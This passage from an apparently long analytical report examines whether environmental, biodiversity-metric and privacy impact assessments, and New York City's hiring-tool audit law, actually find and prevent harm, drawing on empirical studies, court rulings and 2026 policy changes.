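| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | Not significant |
| 11 | 1.8% | 19.8% | Not significant |
| 12 | 1.8% | 21.6% | Not significant |
| 15 | 1.8% | 27.0% | Not significant |

The twelfth project takes the river past its limit, although it uses no more water than the first. The fish population collapses even though every prediction was accurate and every assessor applied the rule correctly. Lowering the threshold for each project would help only until enough new projects were built. Harms from several companies' AI products could add up in the same way.

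A developer can also exploit the rule. In a critique of British Columbia's assessment thresholds, West Coast Environmental Law warned that companies could often expand in increments to avoid an assessment that the whole project would have needed. The mine in the earlier example might open small and then expand slightly every few years.

Assessors could address this by adding up the effects of all the projects. In a conference presentation on significance, Horvath argues that thresholds are especially important here, because assessors cannot tell whether the total is too much unless they know how much change a river can take. Many places require some assessment of cumulative effects, but these assessments have been poor. In Singh and colleagues' sample, the median number of significant cumulative effects was zero, and no statement proposed any extra mitigation for them. Only 4% of statements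 considered that effects might reinforce or weaken each other. In the river, for example, the remaining water would be warmer and dilute the mine's copper less, so the fish might die well before the flow had fallen by 20%.

In a 2006 paper on Canada, the environmental scientists Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig made a more basic criticism, that an assessment of one project is the wrong place to deal with cumulative effects. Its purpose is to get that project approved, while a river's health depends on everything that happens along it. Assessors often didn't know how much change an ecosystem could bear, and they handled likely future projects badly. Duinker and Greig considered the practice so weak that continuing it did more harm than good. That may be too harsh, since even a poor chapter on cumulative effects can alert people to the other projects on a river. But readers may also assume that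 someone has the total under control. A single developer can't control it, since a mining company, for example, has no power over how much water farms use.

### Does assessment work by changing projects?

Defenders of assessment can reply that accurate prediction was never its main purpose. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor argued that NEPA worked by changing the agencies themselves. To write impact statements, agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service had to employ biologists and other environmental specialists, who could then push for better designs. The engineers had to listen because outsiders might challenge a weak statement in court. On this view, an audit of predictions might miss the most successful assessments, because they prevent the damage before anyone predicts it. For example, a biologist might persuade the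 Corps to move a dam away from a spawning ground before anyone writes the final statement.

There is decent evidence that environmental assessments influence what agencies do. Karkkainen's mitigated findings are one example, since agencies change projects to get below the threshold. Culhane also found that agencies generally kept their promises about mitigation. His team rated 22 of 35 promises "close", and where mitigation was a secondary issue, agencies carried it out in fifteen cases and failed to in one. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995) credit assessment with forcing a "hard look" at a project's effects and helping the people affected to coordinate, but they also report the criticism that this view ignores politics. In 1997 the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, reviewed the law's first 25 years and concluded that it had made agencies consider the consequences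 of their actions. The council also found that some agencies consulted the public only after they had in effect made up their minds.

One project in Culhane's sample shows the process at its best. The Corps planned to blast rock from a shipping channel near Boston, close to petroleum tanks on the shore. Nobody was sure how much the ground would shake, so the Corps promised to keep vibration at the nearest building below 0.5 inches per second and hired a contractor to measure every blast. Over 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23, and the highest was 0.53. The contractor also measured a small child jumping on a carpeted floor in the same building, at 0.52. The Corps didn't need a very accurate prediction because it had a clear limit and would have known at once if a blast exceeded it.

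Most of the other evidence is weaker. Many effectiveness studies rely on case studies or on the opinions of people who carry out assessments, who have some reason to think their work matters. It's also hard to know what a developer would have built without an assessment. A company that expects to make concessions could propose an unnecessarily destructive first design and then take credit for improving it. Approval rates don't help much either. When Singh and colleagues collected their data, governments had approved 78% of the projects and rejected 4%, with the rest undecided. That could mean assessment had improved nearly all of the projects, or that it was a formality.

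Accuracy also still matters under Taylor's argument, because a biologist has to predict where the damage will be to know what to change. If assessors look only four years past a mine's closure, nobody will redesign the mine to prevent acid in its fortieth year. The evidence therefore supports a fairly modest defence of assessment, which is that it often improves projects where the danger is familiar and someone in the agency is looking for it. The evidence is much weaker on how much damage assessment prevents overall, because so few people have measured the damage afterwards.

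### US law since 2025

The threat of a lawsuit, which gave Taylor's specialists much of their influence, is now weaker. On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), courts must give agencies substantial deference under NEPA, and the agency didn't have to consider projects separate from the railway in time and place. It could therefore leave out the effects of extra oil drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. According to a commentary from ACOEL, a college of environmental lawyers, agencies will probably write far fewer full statements as a result, though they may still choose to study wider effects.

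Congress has since gone further with a law to speed up approvals for energy and other infrastructure, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (CBS News, *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*, 2026). The bill the Senate passed put new limits on how long lawsuits can last and on the scope and length of NEPA reviews (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). Supporters included renewable energy and fossil fuel companies, while many environmental groups warned of disaster (Gearino and Lavelle, *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*, 2026).

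The supporters have a point about paperwork. Holland & Hart's *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) reports that as early as 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality complained that the impact statement had become "an end in itself, rather than a means to making better decisions". The law firm partly blames agencies' fear of litigation. Agencies that worry less about being sued could write shorter and franker statements. They would also have less reason to add a treatment plant to a project to avoid writing an impact statement.

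## What is lost when one score stands for biodiversity?

Many predictions in environmental assessments were too vague to check. In England, by contrast, developers must convert the habitats on a site into *biodiversity units* and show that the total will be at least 10% higher after they build. The calculation is easy to check, and researchers have also compared the scores with counts of plants, birds and insects, a direct test of construct validity that few official scores get.

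### The 10% rule

The rule, known as *biodiversity net gain*, comes from the Environment Act 2021 and took effect in 2024. Unless a project is exempt, the developer must get the local council to approve a plan for the gain before work begins. The developer can improve habitats on the site, pay a landowner to do so elsewhere or, as a last resort, buy credits from the government.

Since August 6, 2026, the government has exempted sites of 0.2 hectares or less from the rule (FarmingUK, *Smaller farm buildings to escape mandatory BNG assessments*, 2026). Bristol Tree Forum, a local campaign group, collected 505 biodiversity gain plans from 59 planning authorities and estimated that the exemption removes roughly half of all development sites from the rule (*Small sites, big losses*, 2026). Because those sites are small, they presumably account for well under half of the lost habitat.

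On October 28 the government announced another exemption, for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. The RSPB, a bird charity, objects in *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) that such land can be rich in wildlife, and gives the example of Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery with 3,200 species. Canvey Wick is much larger than the exempt sites, but it shows that a site's industrial past is a poor guide to what lives there.

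In national planning policy published in August, the government also told councils not to require more than 10%. A campaign group threatened legal action, and Lifescape Project's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government* reports that ministers have since confirmed that councils can still aim higher. The government is also extending the system to major infrastructure, with new guidance in *Biodiversity net gain* (2026) from Defra, the UK's environment department.

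### How the units add up

The formula for existing habitat is:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Developers multiply the gain from new or improved habitat by further numbers below 1, because the work may fail, take years or happen far away. The values below come from Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023) and *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), which the department last updated in June 2026.

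| Factor | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Size of the habitat | Hectares |
| Distinctiveness | How rare, protected and rich in species this type of habitat is | 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
| Condition | How close this patch is to the best state for its type | Usually 1 (poor) to 3 (good) |
| Strategic significance | Whether the habitat and place fit a local plan for nature | 1, 1.10 or 1.15 |
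| Difficulty | How uncertain the methods for creating or improving the habitat are | 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0.1 |
| Delay | Years until the habitat reaches its target state | 0.70 for 10 years, 0.34 for 30 |
| Distance | How far off-site habitat is from the development | 1, 0.75 or 0.5 |

Suppose a developer wants to build on a 2-hectare meadow with a distinctiveness of 4, a condition of 2 and a strategic significance of 1. The meadow is worth 2 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 units, so a 10% gain requires 17.6 units.

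If the developer builds on the whole meadow, it must replace all 17.6 units elsewhere. Suppose it creates similar grassland in the same council area, on bare land that scores zero units, and the work is of medium difficulty and takes ten years. Each new hectare counts as 4 × 2 × 0.67 × 0.70, or about 3.75 units, so the developer needs 4.7 hectares to replace 2. In a neighbouring council area it would need about 6.3. The reductions therefore provide a substantial margin for failure and delay.

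Developers also have to follow *trading rules*, which limit what can replace a lost habitat. They must replace a habitat that scores 6 for distinctiveness with the same type, but can replace one that scores 2 with any habitat that scores at least as high. They can't use hedgerow or river units to make up for lost meadows. The formula doesn't cover losses of irreplaceable habitats such as ancient woodland, for which developers have to agree separate compensation.

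### Three sites worth 16 units

England's statutory biodiversity metric gives all cropland a fixed condition score of 1, however the farmer manages it. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception to the assumption behind this score. Scientists at the Rothamsted research station have grown wheat without herbicide on part of a field called Broadbalk since 1968. Samples from there were the only ones from any habitat in the study with more than one threatened plant species (shepherd's needle and corn buttercup).

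| Invented site | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow in moderate condition | 2 × 4 × 2 × 1 | 16 |
| Wheat field that the farmer sprays every year | 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 16 |
| Wheat field without herbicide, with both threatened plants | 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 16 |

A developer would owe no more units for building on the unsprayed field than on the sprayed one. The developer could provide those units by creating a meadow, which scores higher per hectare but would do little for plants that grow in ploughed soil. Other laws or a careful planning officer might protect the plants, but the score would give no reason to protect them.

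Some condition scores discourage features that insects use. Assessors mark grassland down if more than 5% of it is scrub, bare ground or plants that count as signs of poor condition. Those plants include thistles and nettles, which reduce grazing but feed pollinators. Marshall and colleagues trace these criteria to an older scheme for assessing farmland. A landowner who clears scrub and thistles to gain more units could leave fewer insects.

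### Do higher scores mean more wildlife?

The first of three studies, *No consistent relationship found between habitat scores determined using the Biodiversity Metric* (Hawkins, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2022), compared an earlier version of the metric with records of protected and declining species. It covered 110 patches of cropland, woodland and grassland from planning applications in five council areas. Patches with more units did not have significantly more of these species. Condition had a significant effect, but in an unexpected direction, and there was some sign that "fairly poor" patches had the most.

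This is suggestive, but the counts depended heavily on who had looked. Consultants who walked the sites found 581 protected species across all the patches, while local record centres had 43 on file. Many of the animals also move around or appear only in some seasons, so a single visit could easily miss them.

Marshall and colleagues had better wildlife data, from long-term monitoring at 24 sites across England. They scored the habitats themselves and compared the scores with 1,004 small plant plots, bird counts at eight sites and butterfly counts at 13. Higher-scoring plots had more plant species, and their plants were rarer and had declined more. But the scores did not predict the number of threatened plant species or any of the ten bird and butterfly measures.

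Even the effects on plants were small. Each extra unit per hectare was associated with about 1% more plant species, so the highest-scoring habitat in the study (24) would have only about a quarter more species than the lowest (2). The meadow in the example has 8 units per hectare, so a 10% gain would add 0.8 units, or less than 1% more plant species. Some link with plant rarity is also expected, because the distinctiveness scores partly reflect how rare each habitat is.

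The bird and butterfly results are less certain because a study of 8 or 13 sites can easily miss a modest effect. Also, most of the sites were nature reserves, while developers mostly build on ordinary land.

In *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary farmland as well as conservation areas. They trapped beetles, spiders and other ground-dwelling animals on 14 parcels of land in 2022 and 22 more in 2023, when they also used DNA to identify many of the species. They found no reliable link between a parcel's score and the number of animals or species. Parcels of the same type and condition had very different communities, and nationally scarce species turned up about as often on low-scoring land as on high-scoring land.

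Duffus and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 36 parcels was too small to detect a weak link reliably. They argue that this matters less than it seems because councils use the score one site at a time, so the differences should be visible even in a few sites. That standard is fair for a score that can determine what happens to a particular field. But a link too weak to detect in this sample could still do some good on average over thousands of developments.

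The three studies had different faults, which makes their broad agreement more convincing. The metric seems to track plants weakly and to be a poor guide to the animals on a particular site. None of the studies followed a site before and after development, so they don't show whether the 10% rule has helped or harmed wildlife overall.

### More units on less land

A developer can also raise the score while reducing the area of habitat. Suppose a 2-hectare field of poor grassland has a distinctiveness of 2 and a condition of 1, so it is worth 4 units. The developer builds on one hectare and promises to improve the other to a distinctiveness of 4 and a condition of 2, which would make it worth 8 units.

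The remaining hectare would rise from 2 units to 8. Because the improvement is of medium difficulty and takes ten years, the developer can count 0.67 × 0.70 of that increase, or about 2.8 units. That brings the total to 4.8, a 20% gain, although half the grassland has gone. The trade may be good if the new meadow thrives, but the site will have lost half its units if the developer never improves the remaining hectare.

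Something similar happened in six council areas that adopted net gain before it was compulsory. Hawkins and colleagues summarise a 2021 study of these areas led by Sophus zu Ermgassen, an ecological economist who also worked on their paper. Developers reported a 20% increase in units, but the area of open green space outside urban habitats fell by 34%. The vast majority of the gains came from grassland and shrubs that developers promised to create on their own sites.

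Zu Ermgassen's team warned that these on-site gains fell into a "governance gap" and might be unenforceable. The formula's difficulty factor accounts for the risk that a meadow fails to establish, but not the risk that the developer never sows it. The law now requires developers to maintain significant on-site gains for at least 30 years, so the 2021 results don't show how well councils enforce the current rule. But a council still has to inspect the site, possibly long after the developer has sold the houses. Until it does, the official gain is a prediction, much like the mitigation promised in an environmental impact statement.

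The reductions for difficulty and delay also favour habitats that are quick and easy to create. Suppose a hectare of rare habitat with a distinctiveness of 6 is hard to create and would take 30 years to reach good condition. It counts as 6 × 3 × 0.33 × 0.34, or about 2 units. A hectare of easy grassland with a distinctiveness of 4 that reaches moderate condition in five years counts as about 6.7. Discounting a risky promise is sensible, but a developer who wants units cheaply will choose the grassland. Marshall and colleagues report that ordinary grassland and mixed scrub are usually the most efficient choices.

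### What the score does well

Before the rule, a developer and a council could argue indefinitely about whether a few new trees made up for a lost meadow. A common score lets them compare designs, and Defra encourages developers to use it from the time they choose a site. If moving a road saves 3 units, the developer can compare the cost of moving it with the cost of creating 3 units elsewhere. Defra's *The statutory biodiversity metric* (2024) says the distance factor encourages developers to put new habitat on or near the site.

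The score also creates a useful public record. Bristol Tree Forum could estimate the effect of the 2026 exemption because developers had filed hundreds of plans in the same format. Hawkins and colleagues used similar records to test the metric itself. Neither analysis would have been possible if developers had filed only general promises to respect local wildlife.

Despite their results, Marshall and colleagues note that developers routinely did large net damage to nature in the past, so even a rule that only prevented losses would be a big improvement. The market for units could also bring in an estimated £135 million to £274 million a year for conservation. How much that money helps birds and insects depends on what landowners do to earn it.

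### "Not a substitute for expert ecological advice"

Defra's guide describes the metric's units as "a proxy for biodiversity" and tells users to combine them with local evidence and expert advice. The ecologist Jo Treweek, who developed the original framework with Bill Butcher, also co-wrote the Hawkins and Marshall studies, which tested the metric.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects a habitat score to predict beetle numbers. A simple score may also be better than a more complete one that people can't use. An earlier version of the metric included a factor for how well a habitat connects to others, which matters a lot to animals that can't travel far. Defra's team removed the factor because users found it too hard to apply.

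The reply is a weaker defence of how the law uses the score. The 10% duty applies to units, so a developer can meet it without any increase in birds or insects. A council can refuse planning permission because of a rare species, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can look beyond test scores. But the species doesn't change how many units the developer owes.

The reply also depends on someone surveying the species. Hawkins and colleagues found that site visits revealed far more than existing records did, which supports the designers' advice. But Duffus and colleagues warned in 2025 that the government was proposing to collect less species data to speed up planning. If councils have only the score, they won't be able to tell the two wheat fields apart.

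## Did privacy assessments find and prevent privacy harms?

Researchers have rarely studied whether privacy assessments prevent harm, although US federal agencies have had to write them since 2003 and organisations in the European Union since 2018. Most research covers whether organisations write the assessments and how good the assessments are. One reason is that people disagree about what a privacy harm is. Ecologists could test England's habitat scores by counting plants and beetles, but there is no similar way to count privacy harms.

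### Three ways to describe one privacy problem

Suppose Maya installs a weather app that records her phone's location every few minutes. The app's owner sells the records to a data broker. Anyone who buys them can work out where she sleeps and works, and that she visits a fertility clinic on Tuesdays.

The law professor Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy, from the early 2000s, sorts things that people and organisations do into 16 types in four groups, as Chapman, Smith and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025). The app's tracking is *information collection*. The broker does *information processing* when it matches the records with property registers to find Maya's name, and the sale is *information dissemination*. Using the records to pressure her about the clinic would be *invasion*. An assessor can use the list to check what a system does, but an activity on the list doesn't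 necessarily hurt anyone.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of its setting. These norms cover who may send which information to whom, and on what terms. If Maya calls an ambulance, the dispatcher should get her exact location even if she is too ill to agree to it. But if she shares her location with an app and her employer buys the same coordinates from a broker, that breaks the norms under which she shared them. The theory explains well why the same data can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, but it is much harder to turn into a checklist, because an assessor has to know the norms of every setting, and a new kind of app may not have any yet.

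*Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) lists seven types of harm, and Maya's records could cause all of them.

| Type of harm | How it could happen to Maya |
|---|---|
| Physical | A violent former partner finds her new address |
| Economic | A burglar learns when she is out |
| Reputational | Colleagues find out about the clinic and gossip |
| Psychological | She worries about who has the records |
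| Autonomy | She stops going to the clinic to avoid being tracked |
| Discrimination | An employer rejects her because she might become pregnant |
| Relationship | Her sister learns of the treatment from someone else and trusts her less |

An earlier draft had 14 types, which the legal review site Jotwell lists. Solove explained that readers had found 14 categories unwieldy and that many seemed to overlap. The shorter list is easier to use, but some of the original distinctions now appear only as subcategories.

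Citron and Solove wrote the list for US judges, who often dismiss privacy cases because plaintiffs can't show financial or physical injury. They say privacy harms fit badly into the law because many are tiny for each person and spread over millions of people, many lie in the future, and some fall on society as a whole. If selling the records does 50 cents' worth of harm to each of 20 million users, the total is $10 million, but nobody will go to court over 50 cents. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, can count a small harm to many people as substantial. So a threshold can cover dispersed harm, which the AI labs' categories mostly leave out.

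The law professor Ryan Calo argues in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* that a privacy violation and a privacy harm can also occur separately. If the broker loses Maya's records before anyone looks at them, she has suffered a violation but perhaps no harm. People can also suffer harm without a violation, for example when they fear surveillance that isn't happening. Chapman and colleagues analysed 369 incidents that 151 people in the United States described in a January 2025 survey. In 13% of the reports, people felt that they were under surveillance, and many believed that their phones were listening to their conversations. The researchers think those people were probably wrong about the listening.

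The most common harm in the survey was a loss of psychological safety, such as fear of what might happen next. The researchers say this harm is missing from Citron and Solove's list, but that is partly a matter of definition, since the list includes emotional distress. The survey can't show how common each harm is in the population, because the researchers asked people about randomly chosen types of incident. Still, an assessor who looked only for theft and fraud would miss most of what the respondents described.

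### What the two laws require

Under Section 208 of the US E-Government Act of 2002, a federal agency such as the National Park Service must write a *privacy impact assessment* (PIA) before it builds or buys, for example, an app that records where hikers go. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, requires the agency to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, propose ways to reduce each risk, explain its final design and record which choices it made because of the assessment. The agency's chief information officer or a similar official reviews the PIA. The agency then publishes it if "practicable" and sends it to OMB with its budget request.

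Congress roughly modelled the privacy assessment requirement on NEPA, the environmental law, and the act likewise doesn't forbid an agency from building an intrusive system. It also gives the public no formal part in preparing the assessment. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, point out that outsiders may therefore see a system only once it is well developed, when they can change details but rarely the basic technology.

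Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as public bodies. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, first has to judge whether its plans are likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In 2017 the EU's data protection regulators published nine criteria to help with this:

- scoring or profiling people
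- automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive or highly personal data
- data on a large scale
- matching or combining datasets
- data about vulnerable people
- new technology, or new uses of technology
- processing that can keep people from using a right, a service or a contract

In most cases, a controller that meets two of the criteria should do an assessment. Maya's weather app meets at least three, because it monitors people systematically, operates on a large scale, and collects highly personal data. But the number of criteria met is a poor measure of danger. A charity with a list of 300 refugees' medical conditions might meet only two, even though a leak could get some of the refugees killed.

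The controller then describes what it plans to do with the data, judges whether this is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and chooses measures against them. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and "where appropriate" it seeks the views of the people concerned. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. It can skip this consultation if it expects its own measures to reduce the risk enough. US agencies can avoid a full environmental impact statement in much the same way. The GDPR doesn't require the controller to publish the assessment.

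In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 35 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Each country's regulator now has its own list of the kinds of processing that need an assessment. Under the proposal, EU regulators would prepare a single list of these, another of the kinds that don't need one, and a common template and method. Common lists would make it harder for controllers to decide that the duty doesn't apply to them, and a template would make assessments easier to compare. But a template can encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking about the risk.

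### The same chip in two US agencies

Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two US agencies assessed the same technology under the same law. The State Department planned to put radio chips, which a machine can read without contact, in American passports. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to put them in the forms that foreign visitors carry, as part of a border programme called US-VISIT.

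The State Department's seven-paragraph PIA for the electronic passport didn't mention the radio chip, any privacy risk or any alternative. In its proposed rule of February 2005, the department argued that the data needed no encryption because the chip held only what anyone could read on the passport's data page. But an unprotected chip might let a stranger read a closed passport in someone's pocket by radio, which a thief or terrorist could use to pick out Americans in a crowd. Officials had discussed the problem internally as early as January 2003, but didn't order tests until February 2005, months after finishing the PIA.

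After criticism, the department added encryption, a code that locks the chip, and shielding to the passport's cover. These changes delayed the passport by a year. They gave people some protection from a privacy harm, but the critics deserve the credit, because the privacy impact assessment had not named the danger.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote two privacy impact assessments (PIAs) for US-VISIT, although guidance from the Office of Management and Budget didn't require them for systems that hold data only about foreigners. The PIAs were 8 and 33 pages long and included charts of the threats and the measures against them. The chips in US-VISIT's forms would hold only a number linked to a database, so a stranger who read one would not learn anyone's name. DHS's privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, and DHS used some of the points they raised in later PIAs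 and in the design. DHS dropped the chips in 2007 because they couldn't be used to verify that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the PIA process helped expose this weakness, though they can't prove it.

They attribute the difference between the agencies to three conditions:

- **A privacy officer with power.** The law that created DHS required it to have one. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who held the post first, reported directly to the head of the department, Tom Ridge, and kept both DHS and the White House from editing the PIAs. At the State Department, the responsible official was the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties. That post was vacant for more than a year after May 2005.
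- **Expert staff in the right places.** Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who had run privacy programmes elsewhere. She also placed privacy officers inside the units that built the systems, including US-VISIT.
- **Outside experts who could ask questions.** A committee of specialists from companies and universities met every quarter, and officials had to explain their projects to it.

The first two conditions explain more than the third. A DHS document records that the department published its first US-VISIT assessment in January 2004 and updated it that September. DHS didn't appoint the committee's first members until February 2005, so the committee could have improved only later versions. Pressure from Congress may also have mattered. In December 2003, a month before the first assessment came out, Senator Joe Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, complained that DHS had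 not done one.

These causes are hard to separate with only two cases. DHS was also a new department, where a privacy office had no settled habits to overcome, while the State Department was more than two centuries old. The conditions at DHS didn't last. After Kelly resigned, her post stayed empty for ten months. Her successor had little experience of privacy policy, and a new head of the department moved authority over privacy elsewhere.

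### What US audits found

Bamberger and Mulligan report that, by agencies' own figures for 2006, 16% of the systems that needed a PIA had no complete and current one. At DHS, which wrote the model PIA for US-VISIT, the share was 76%, the highest of the agencies they list.

The State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its systems, apparently because agencies understood the terms differently. Ranking the two departments by this figure would have put the State Department far ahead, although the one PIA that researchers examined closely was nearly useless. The digital rights group CDT (2008) told a Senate committee that most State Department PIAs were one or two pages long, while those at some other agencies, such as DHS, were 25 to 35 pages.

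The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security had developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing the privacy risks. It also found that the Internal Revenue Service's privacy impact assessment for its data mining didn't adequately address what the law required.

Harm sometimes followed where assessments were weak. In 2008, news broke that contractors had looked at the passport files of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and John McCain, three senators running for president. Nextgov's *No Hearings on Privacy Assessments?* (2008) linked this to agencies' lax attitude to privacy impact assessments (PIAs). A good PIA should have considered who could open the files, but nobody can show that it would have stopped a curious contractor who already had permission to use the system.

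The complaints haven't changed much since. When OMB asked in January 2024 how PIAs could better address privacy risks, including those from AI, the privacy group EPIC (2024) urged it to make agencies comply with existing rules.

### What researchers know about assessments in practice

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, by Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), is the most thorough review. They searched four databases for studies of privacy assessments in real organisations and narrowed 746 records to 45 studies. Many of these were case studies or first-hand accounts by people who carry out assessments.

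European studies in the review describe some of the same problems as the American audits. In the Netherlands, van Puijenbroek and Hoepman interviewed data protection officers in 2017. The officers found it hard to say how likely or severe a risk was, and their organisations did little or no auditing of finished assessments. But assessments were better when project owners and managers had to sign them. Practitioners in focus groups told Ferra and colleagues that people often did an assessment as a routine task and then "put [it] on a shelf". Friedewald and colleagues found that assessors overlooked risks outside normal operations, such as police access to the data, and gave employees' privacy a low priority.

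Several studies found that organisations assessed the wrong risk. They considered the fines or reputational damage they might face after a leak, and gave less thought to the people whose data they held. The company behind Maya's app, for example, would worry about a lawsuit over the sale of her records but ignore the danger from her violent former partner. As with environmental assessments, the organisation that wants the project usually also pays the assessors.

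People who did assessments early reported that they could still change a design cheaply and that developers became more aware of privacy. These reports are plausible, but they mostly come from people who do or sell assessments for a living.

Hardly any of this research measures harm. Iwaya and colleagues found only four quantitative studies, all surveys, and none reported confidence intervals. In the one with a representative sample, European regulators gave their opinions, which can't show whether assessed systems hurt fewer people than they would have without the assessments.

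Simply comparing systems with and without assessments wouldn't show whether assessments prevent harm either, because the GDPR requires them only for high-risk systems. Suppose that in a given year, without assessments, 10% of high-risk systems and 2% of low-risk ones would expose someone's data, and that an assessment halves the risk. Then 5% of the assessed systems would expose data, compared with 2% of the others. Assessments would look harmful even though they had prevented half of the incidents in the systems they covered.

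### When the form becomes the duty

The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered a theory of why assessments so often turn into paperwork. She studied US laws against discrimination at work, which left it unclear how employers could show that they had complied. Employers responded by creating written policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers then spread the idea that an employer with these structures was obeying the law. Edelman and her colleagues found that judges in federal cases from 1965 to 1999 increasingly accepted the structures as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether they worked.

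Edelman used the term *symbolic compliance* for structures that looked right but changed little. This doesn't require dishonesty, since a complaints officer may work hard and sincerely while managers keep promoting the same people. Other structures do real good, so a researcher has to look at the results to know which kind a company has.

The law professor Ari Waldman applied the theory to privacy in *Industry Unbound* (2021). He interviewed lawyers, engineers and privacy staff at technology companies and watched some of them at work. He found that legal duties such as impact assessments often became forms and checklists that staff completed to create a record for regulators. Other companies sold software to produce the paperwork. Engineers tended to understand privacy narrowly, as encryption and security. An engineer at Maya's weather app might therefore encrypt her location records well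 and still approve their sale to the broker.

Bamberger and Mulligan's later research is more hopeful. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed privacy officers, regulators and others in the United States and four European countries. In the United States and Germany, they found leading privacy officers who had access to top management and had staff inside business units, much as Kelly had at DHS. These officers treated privacy as a matter of customers' expectations and tried to influence products early. American officers could also cite an unpredictable regulator and laws that forced companies to tell customers about data breaches.

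In Edelman's theory, vague laws let companies define compliance for themselves. But Bamberger and Mulligan think vagueness can also help a privacy officer, because a company that can't be sure completing a form will satisfy the regulator has a reason to listen to the officer.

The two projects also interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out privacy officers known as leaders in the field, who probably worked at better companies than average and may have overestimated their own influence. Waldman also interviewed engineers, and found that what senior privacy officers believed often didn't reach the people who designed the products. Both accounts could easily be true of the same company, but Waldman's probably better describes an ordinary one. Bamberger and Mulligan's evidence shows that privacy officers can have influence, at least where they have power and outsiders are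 watching. Neither project measured whether users were harmed less.

### Employers who decide whether the law applies to them

A company doesn't even need to fill in a form if it can decide that the law doesn't cover it. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers hiring discrimination, but it has produced unusually good evidence on this problem. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year, publish the audit, and tell applicants about the tool.

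*Null Compliance* (2024) explains that, under the definition the city adopted, the law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score or ranking, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and work experience 30% each, while another uses the same software but gives the score 33% and the interview 34%. Only the first needs an audit, although the software might treat applicants just as unfairly at both. Outsiders can't see the weights, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it isn't covered.

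The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 38/50, or 0.76. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a possible problem. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

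In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance*. They searched each employer's website and job listings as an applicant might, for up to half an hour. After the researchers had verified the results and written to the employers, they had this count:

| Employers | Number checked | Audits posted | Notices posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
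| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Some of these 373 employers had no such software, some had decided that the definition didn't cover theirs, and some might have sent notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. How many of them broke the law is unknown. The compliance rate for audits would be 90% if 20 of the employers needed one, but 10% if 180 did. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has no duties under it. Of the 26 firms that replied to their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit along with a long statement that its software wasn't covered.

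The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue the client for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Employers also left out about a fifth of the ratios, as the rules allow when a group makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups, who already face discrimination.

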